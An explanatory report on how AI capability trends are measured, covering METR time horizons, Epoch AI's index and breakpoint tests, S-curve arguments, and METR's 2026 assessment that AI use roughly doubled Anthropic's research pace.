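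METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed greatly in length and the data for many of the benchmarks were less reliable. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a large gap in ability, but repeated tests on later models are needed to show whether it is growing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks but said much more work was needed.

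Witkin also objects that METR relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers to time the tasks. METR's method gives this objection some support. Each task gets only about four attempts, most of the people timed went to one of the world's top 100 universities, and only successful attempts count. If only the fastest people manage to finish a hard task, its recorded length will be shorter than most professionals would need. METR thinks the bias instead makes the recorded lengths too long, because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does similar work every day. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster.

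As with the estimated times for long tasks, these biases affect the measured pace of growth only if they vary with task length. That is quite possible, since background knowledge probably saves more time on a day's work than on a five-minute job. Suppose the recorded times are right for tasks near GPT-4's horizon but four times too long for those near GPT-5's. GPT-5's horizon would then fall from 214 minutes to about 54, which is still more than fifteen times GPT-4's. The doubling time between the two models would lengthen from 148 days to about 223.

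### Human time as difficulty, and the 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR published its result for Mythos Preview. He points out that METR's chart covers only software development, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do most things a person can do in 16 hours. His example is watching a new two-hour film and discussing its main plot points sensibly, which takes a person little expertise. METR agrees that a two-hour horizon doesn't cover all two-hour intellectual tasks, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

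The time a task takes humans works better as a measure of difficulty within software. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time experts take strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian also found a good overall relationship between the two, despite the flat stretch. But GPT-5 had mixed results on tasks of similar length, which shows that other factors matter a lot too.

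Marcus's other main objection is that 50% is a low bar. He says reliability is the key problem with generative AI and that the suite would have plenty of room left if METR required 80% or 95% success. According to Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours at 50% but only about 4 hours at 80%. METR also publishes the 80% figures but says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Faulty tasks would also matter much more at that threshold. If 2% of the tasks at every length were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, so it would have no 99% horizon.

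Requiring a higher success rate lowers every horizon, but it doesn't necessarily change how fast horizons grow. If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two have identical doubling times. Nguyen and Fithian report that fits with a shared β predict held-out results better than METR's usual method, which fits a separate β for each model. METR also finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons.

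Individual models can still depart from that pattern. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was similar to those of older models.

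## How researchers test for a change of pace

The record-holders on the ECI suggest very different speeds depending on where the comparison starts and stops. These figures use the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index:

| From | To | Gain | Time | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 15 months | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | 12.7 | 6 months | 26 |
| o1 | Claude Fable 5 | 19.8 | 18 months | 13 |
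| GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5 | 36.3 | 39 months | 11 |

Progress after o1 looks more than four times as fast as progress before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But each rate is based on only two scores, and the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone means the earlier rate could be anywhere from about zero to 7 points a year.

More than a third of the total gain came in the second half of 2024. An analyst can treat those six months as a one-time jump or as the start of a faster trend. Statistical tests use every record-holder instead of two, but the analyst still has to make this kind of choice.

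### Finding a breakpoint

The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a breakpoint:

ECI = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the breakpoint. The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b until then and b + c afterward. A computer tries many values of T, finds the best a, b and c for each, and keeps the T with the smallest total squared error.

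Epoch AI first applied this method to 17 record-holding models released between December 2021 and November 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fit best. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. On METR's logarithmic scale, a 40% steeper line means that the doubling time falls from seven months to five.

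Two connected lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the pace changed. Two standard scores, AIC and BIC, correct for this by adding a penalty for every extra parameter, and a lower score is better. The second line adds two parameters, its slope and the breakpoint. The improved fit lowered both scores by about 9 points, while the penalty raised AIC by 4 and BIC by 5.7. Epoch AI calculated that this favours two lines by 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. Two lines also had the better AIC in 90% of 2,000 randomly resampled versions of the data, and the better BIC in about 80%.

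This is fairly good evidence of a change, but the odds probably overstate its strength. Both scores count the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter, even though the computer searched thousands of dates for the one that made the break look best.

The date is much less certain than the headline suggests, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but the first such model came out on 12 September 2024, after the date interval ends.

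The method may explain the mismatch. Because the two lines have to meet, they can represent a sudden jump in September only by steepening earlier. The data for this test also seem to contain a dating error. They give Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132 and a release date of May 2024, but Epoch AI's later table lists two versions of that model, one from May with a score of 127 and one from September with a score of 133. If the first analysis paired the September score with the May release date, that would also have moved the breakpoint earlier.

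The slope before the break, 8.3 points a year, averages a fast period and a slow one, which a model with a single breakpoint can't separate. DeepMind's Gopher, the earliest record-holder, scores 104 in December 2021, and GPT-4 scores 126 in March 2023. The index rose by about 17 points a year between them, slightly faster than the average of 15.5 since the break, and then barely moved for a year. However, Gopher's score is uncertain, with an interval from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023. It also reports that leaving those years out makes little difference to its conclusions.

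Ho and colleagues ran a similar test in the paper that introduced the index's method. They also found a breakpoint in April 2024, with slopes equivalent to about 8 ECI points a year before it and 16 after. The later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration. Both analyses use largely the same scores, so the second adds little independent support.

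### Eight curves, tested on later data

A breakpoint test compares only two shapes, a straight line and a bent one. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight shapes on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a newer version of the machine-learning coding test.

| Curve | What it implies about the pace |
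|---|---|
| One straight line | It stays constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | It can jump, change or both |
| Straight line with an optional breakpoint | It can change once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | It rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It keeps rising, as a power of time |
| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage each year |
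| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit, because a flexible curve can closely fit random variation in past data and still predict the next result badly. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. It measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rely mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

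It also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The fourth used daily values from lines drawn between successive records, which corrects for release frequency. If developers set twelve small records in one year and two large ones in the next, a list of records gives the first year six times as much weight as the second, while daily values give both years equal weight.

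Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and this held across all four versions of the data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

Epoch AI then checked whether the winning curve depended on a few observations. It dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the daily values, and counted how often a different curve won. On individual measures, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the separate lines. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for any particular shape or rate.

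Testing on later data also didn't remove all the benefit of hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none had come out. Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when it already knew that these models had made a difference. The "reasoning" label also partly reflects when a model was released. Over the same few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning, so the test can't show which of these changes mattered most.

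WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent training. If so, the acceleration may be strongest on work that suits reinforcement learning. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace.

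### One step or continuing acceleration?

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI part of this analysis, fitting one line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models, each the best of its kind at release. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

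This is a single step from one steady pace to a faster one. Continuing acceleration would mean that the pace itself keeps rising. The difference looks like this in points gained per year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 6 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Continuing acceleration | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

Someone who compares only the first year with the third can't tell whether the pace rose once or kept rising. These two patterns suggest different causes and different futures. A new training method could produce a single rise, while a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research could make the pace keep rising.

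The scores up to June 2026 look like one step change in pace. The index rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But noise could still hide a mild, continuing acceleration. If the pace started at 14 points a year and increased steadily by 4 each year, the index would be only 2 points above a straight line after one year. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for January 2027 is about 10 points wide, and the index would take more than a year and a half to leave an interval that wide centered on the line.

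Later scores don't settle the question. No model set a record between 9 June and the end of August, which could have looked like the start of a plateau, but then the record jumped. Epoch AI's line predicts a record of 168.6 for late November, with an interval of 165 to 175. The actual record is 173 on a newer edition, or about 171 to 173 on the September scale, based on a comparison with older models. That is above the line but within the interval.

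A second break may have occurred in a narrower skill, research taste, which is the judgement involved in planning experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) tests AI systems against human experts on this skill. It looks for breaks with a Chow test, which splits the data at a date and checks whether fitting a separate line to each part reduces the squared error by more than chance would explain. The clearest break came with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The study's main measure, which it calls a compute multiplier, doubled every 14 months before then and has doubled every three months since.

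Rising general capability doesn't seem to explain this break. When *TasteVal* plots the same measure against the ECI instead of the date, it doubles every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. Research skill may therefore have accelerated again while the general index stayed close to its trend line. This result comes from one new test and needs confirmation from others.

### The case for an S-curve

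Only two of Epoch AI's eight curves could have shown a slowdown, because the other six either stay straight or bend upwards. None of the eight was an S-curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that an S-curve is a serious alternative and that METR dismissed it too quickly.

Researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth in minutes is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so by this account growth had already begun to slow. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, and METR's horizons around that date were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

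The S-curve fitted those models much more closely than METR's exponential did, with typical errors of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But the comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. On the logarithmic scale, halving a 5-minute horizon is as big an error as halving a 160-minute one, but in squared minutes the second error counts about 1,000 times as much. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured the errors on the same models they used to fit the curves.

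Their second argument explains how growth could look exponential right up to a plateau. It treats the time horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = g₁ × base ability × (1 + g₂ × reasoning ability)

Reasoning ability counts as zero for models without reasoning training. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and g₁ and g₂ set how much each contributes. In this account, base ability grew quickly as developers scaled up models and data, then began to level off, and gains in reasoning kept the total rising. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026. After that, METR's keeps climbing, while this one levels off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

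Ge and colleagues also tried exponential growth in both components and got a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the S-curves. They take this as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But METR's simple exponential, with an error of 340, is a special case of their two-part exponential in which reasoning contributes nothing. If both had been fitted by the same rule, the two-part version could not have had a larger error. Its large error is therefore probably due more to the fitting method than to exponential growth.

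They also prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. However, an S-curve's percentage growth falls from the start, so the product's must also fall, and the theorem can't explain why METR's doubling times became shorter. The model they fitted to the data can explain this, because the "1 +" in its equation lets reasoning contribute very little at first and much more later.

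### Did the slowdown arrive?

Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, well above the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* criticises the habit of responding to every rising trend by predicting an S-curve. According to a summary by Random Chaos, the post uses this paper as one of several examples of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early.

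The result for Claude Opus 4.5 was inconclusive because its interval ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The result for Claude Mythos Preview was much clearer, since even the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, is more than two and a half times the ceiling. METR measured Mythos Preview on the newer suite, where GPT-5's horizon was about 1.6 times as long as on the older one, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

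The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast differs from METR's only after early July, but its dates imply a limit. In the model, reasoning was at its midpoint in June 2026 and base ability was past its own, so each factor could at most double and the horizon could at most quadruple. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes gives a horizon of about 5.6 hours in early July, so the ceiling would be below roughly 22 hours, or 35 if the newer suite lengthens every horizon as much as it did GPT-5's.

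GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a reported horizon of about a working week. That is above both limits, although the comparison is rough because METR used another new set of tasks. The ECI record also rose by about 9 to 11 points between June and November. A plateau that began in July should have appeared in at least one of these measures by now, but it appears in neither. METR's original seven-month trend was also too low, since Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by May.

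These results count against the published dates, but they don't rule out a later S-curve. Moving the midpoint a year later and raising the ceiling would make the curve fit again. Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. *Position*, the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, states more firmly in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

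Astral Codex Ten agrees that no process can grow forever, but it is hard to know when one will stop. Random Chaos reports that the Astral Codex Ten post suggests using Lindy's law when nobody understands the limits well. Under this rule of thumb, a trend's expected remaining life is about equal to its age. In one version, the chance that a trend of age A lasts another x years is A / (A + x). For a seven-year-old trend, the chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. That could serve as a starting point, but it leaves out what researchers know about the limits on chips, money and data.

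### Few records and flexible dates

All these tests use very little data. Epoch AI's first test had 17 record-holders, its September update had 23 models on two lines, and the S-curve paper had 15. Each record must be higher than the one before, so a rising line will usually fit such a series well. A close fit is therefore not strong evidence that the chosen shape is right, even though Epoch AI's two-line model explains 97% of the variation in record scores and METR's exponential explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of its horizons.

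The records also aren't independent. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro count as two points, but they share most of their technology. Luck also affects which models set records, because a model whose score is slightly too high is more likely to set one than a model whose score is slightly too low. Most of these fits give every record the same weight, so GPT-4's uncertain score influences an ECI trend as much as a well-measured score does.

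Similar caution applies to time horizons. A METR (2026) note by one of the original paper's main authors reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every three and a half months. The note also says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

Choosing the break date after seeing the data adds more uncertainty, which an analyst can include or leave out. *TasteVal* gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 4.8 months for the later doubling time when the break is fixed at 11 December 2025. Re-estimating the break date in each resampled dataset widens the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Even the wider interval doesn't account for doubt about whether a break happened, because the analysis assumes one did.

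The starting date can matter just as much. Epoch AI starts its non-reasoning line at GPT-4, which it considers the first true frontier model in the standard index. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the jump from earlier models to GPT-4. The slope of 6 points a year describes the period from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 well, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI normally improved before reasoning models.

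### Agreement between measures that overlap

Three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up, but two of them share benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence than three independent results. The mathematics index combines MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, the OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena data. The first three are also among the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used to build the index behind the ECI. A flaw in FrontierMath, or special training for it, would affect both measures. WeirdML is also in the ECI's data, so if it really didn't accelerate, other benchmarks must have sped up by more than the combined index.

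The measures also share models and assumptions. If developers let models use much more inference compute from one year to the next, scores can rise on every measure at once. The ECI and the mathematics index both use logistic curves to convert scores into ability, so a wrong assumption about how large a point is at different levels could bend both trend lines in the same direction.

Ho and colleagues dropped random benchmarks and recalculated how fast the best models improved. The results ranged from the equivalent of 10 to 15 ECI points a year, so the choice of benchmarks alone can change the apparent pace by half. They also compared benchmarks whose results AI companies had published with benchmarks the companies hadn't reported. Models scored the equivalent of about 3 points higher on the benchmarks companies had reported, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is mildly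 reassuring about companies training models specifically for the tests, but the comparison uses average levels, so it can't show whether the problem grew over time.

The general ability that an index measures may have changed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examined how much of the variation in models' scores on four benchmarks a single common factor could explain. That share peaked in early 2024, close to Epoch AI's first breakpoint, and then fell. If one number describes models less well after that date, a change in the index's slope could partly reflect a change in the mix of skills. By the study's own account, its test can confuse a gradual trend with a sudden break, and four benchmarks are a small basis for such a claim.

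METR's horizons are the most independent check because they come from a separate set of tasks and are measured in human working time. They are distorted by the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between about 2 and 30 minutes, but this probably didn't create the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to October 2024. On the older suite, record horizons rose from about 5 minutes with GPT-4 to 30 minutes that October, so they were in the easy stretch before the break and above it afterwards. Correcting for this would make the earlier growth look slower and the later acceleration larger. The 2024 acceleration therefore has reasonably good support from two different kinds of data, though not from three or four independent ones.

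### How soon could a test detect an acceleration?

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how quickly their method would detect a change. In a typical simulation, 600 models came out over ten years, and each was tested on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks. Ability rose at a steady rate until the start of 2027 and then at least twice as fast. The method estimated the models' abilities from the benchmark scores alone. It then fitted two connected lines to the highest estimates and reported an acceleration if the second slope was steep enough compared with the first.

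With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was barely easier to detect than a twofold one.

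When the simulated pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a real acceleration occurred in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught all of them, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

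Two to three months also looks optimistic for real data. If progress on the ECI doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, while the 90% intervals for the latest record-holders are about 6 points wide. New records are also rare. Only three models set records in Epoch AI's data in the three months after its first breakpoint, in April 2024, and Epoch AI seems to have dated one of them, the Gemini model, too early.

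## Acceleration measured inside one developer: METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

A developer can notice a change of pace before outsiders can, because it tests its models before releasing them and knows what went into them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research there. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup probably came from the company's own use of AI.

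### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's description of the data it saw from Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who measure how AI affects the company's research. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

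METR then gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

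METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to come from confirmation bias. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, and METR itself says this requires more trust than is ideal.

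### Two figures that are easy to confuse

The AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and also covers the company's unreleased models. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted by AP, said Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

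METR's overall judgement, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range describes how unsure METR's staff are and isn't a confidence interval, although thezvi labels it as one. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the overall judgement is about the pace at the end of that period, which could be higher if the pace was still rising.

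Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before METR did. It reported a speed-up of 1.5x or more in its technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and 1.7x in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three estimates share most of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

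METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different sets of benchmarks, and with some models left out. Almost every version still gave a pace about twice as fast, according to Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. These checks make it unlikely that one odd model or test produced the result, but they can't show that an AECI point represents the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. Comparing slopes on such an index requires that assumption.

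### A steeper line or one large jump

Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for such a jump, Ord finds that the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

Anthropic's own figures are roughly consistent with Ord's reading. The company put its earlier trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, its models would gain about 26 points in a year. A trend 1.4 times as steep as the earlier one would account for 19 of those points, leaving a jump of about 7. Anthropic had estimated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, which is close to the jump required, and that Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above. The Opus result suggests that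 whatever raised Mythos's score had not yet raised the scores of Anthropic's other models.

However, training compute normally grows in jumps. If Anthropic's models from March 2024 to October 2025 included a similar increase in size, removing the jump from only the recent period would make the comparison unfair. According to thezvi, a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace could explain the public models, but not the three newest internal ones. Ord's reading also leaves some acceleration.

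Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out in reply to Ord that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is reason to give METR's judgement some extra weight, but it doesn't show that Ord is wrong about the scores.

A second problem is the baseline. METR warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, and that the company's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. Public scores suggest the same. The table uses the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index to compare progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro with progress from those two models to Claude Fable 5.

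| Period | Anthropic's best public model | Best public model from any developer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to November 2025 | 14 points a year | 16 points a year |
| November 2025 to June 2026 | 23 points a year | 17 points a year |

Anthropic's models improved about 1.7 times as fast as before, while the pace of the public frontier hardly changed. Part of Anthropic's faster progress was catching up, since its best model was about 3 points behind Google's in November 2025 and held the record by June. Anthropic's 23 points a year is only 1.4 times the industry's earlier rate of 16. These figures are rough because each rate is based on just two scores.

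Another possible explanation for the smaller gap with rivals, according to METR, is that Anthropic tuned its models to the tests less than its competitors did. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli came away convinced.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the change

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. If ability rises by a fixed amount each time compute multiplies by a fixed factor, then compute that grows 5x every year makes ability rise in a straight line over time. Compute would make that line steeper only if it started growing faster.

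Compute growth would have to increase enormously to double the pace of Anthropic's progress by itself. Suppose compute growth of 5x a year supplied half of the earlier progress and better methods supplied the rest. Compute's contribution would then have to triple, which means growth of 5³, or 125x, a year. A rise from 5x to 10x a year would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

A burst of hiring, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But in Rodriguez's account of the report, these factors can't explain why the acceleration has lasted. A single breakthrough moves the trend line up once but doesn't keep it rising faster.

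AI use, by contrast, kept growing over the year. The speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." METR used this and the redacted evidence to estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

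This means 80% of the increase in pace, which is much less than 80% of Anthropic's progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, and without AI the company would now be moving at 1.2. AI would account for 40% of its current progress. If the pace had gone only from 1 to 1.3, AI would account for about 18%.

The public case is weakest where it rules out steady increases in other spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier, and that the company still ran a small operating loss. A company growing that fast can keep buying more experiments, data and staff, so the boost from these inputs need not be a one-time boost. METR's confident statement is about training compute, which is separate from the compute researchers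 use to try out ideas. METR did see internal figures on headcount and efficiency, and it may have good grounds for ruling these inputs out as the main cause. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

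### Surveys, code and the automation index

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, people using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

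METR's earlier work supports this caution. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents said that AI had made them about 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Three days earlier, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusions about the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic's survey was therefore too weak to show that AI was having only a small effect, just as the Slack polls are too weak to show a huge one.

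Code output is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and found that all of them imply researchers had at least doubled their effective output from coding agents alone. In a very simple model of this kind, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, 8 times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or twice as much research. Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which may be false if AI writes longer programs or makes code so easy to produce that people use it for unimportant things. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and only Claude had checked the mathematics.

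Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's research AI does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the index rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full AI autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Over 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledges that such ratings have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

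The rise from 1% to 26% is fast, but it can't have started the acceleration, which began four months before the February reading. It also doesn't explain a large speed-up by itself. If the percentages were shares of working time, and AI completely took over 26% of it while everything else stayed the same, the researchers would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger effect has to come from AI helping people with the remaining work. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI mainly speeds up research as an assistant.

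In METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, AI agents working alone achieved more modest results. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The agents started near the end of that series, when the easy improvements were gone. Even the best agent was cheaper than people only on budgets up to $3,300, enough for human contributors to make training about 1.3% faster. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the agents' ideas usable but many not very original. These results don't contradict the assessment of Anthropic, because the trial used older public models on small budgets, and because most of the human effort in the contest had gone into ideas that failed, where a fast assistant might help a researcher most. But they are a reason to doubt that agents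 could have produced the same acceleration without people.

### From twice the progress to ten times the research speed

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra takes METR's two main conclusions as given and adds three assumptions.

The first is that capability depends on effective compute, and that AI speeds up only the part that comes from better methods. If s is methods' share of the earlier progress and m is how much faster they must now improve, doubling the total pace requires

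s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If methods accounted for half the progress, they must improve 3 times as fast; if they accounted for two-thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic efficiency discussed earlier give similar answers. If training compute grows 5x a year, m is about 2.7 when efficiency grows 10x a year and about 3.5 when it grows 3x.

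Better methods in turn need both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics:

pace of new methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, effective labour has to increase by a factor of m², so an m of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much.

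The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Suppose keeping up the old pace took 50% more labour every year. A company that uses up ideas twice as fast would then need 1.5², or 2.25, times as much labour after a year. Hiring still supplies 1.5 times as much, so AI has to supply another factor of 1.5. An initial AI speed-up of 6.5x would therefore have to reach almost 10x a year later to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra uses this kind of reasoning to estimate a speed-up of about 10x today, but says it could be substantially more or less.

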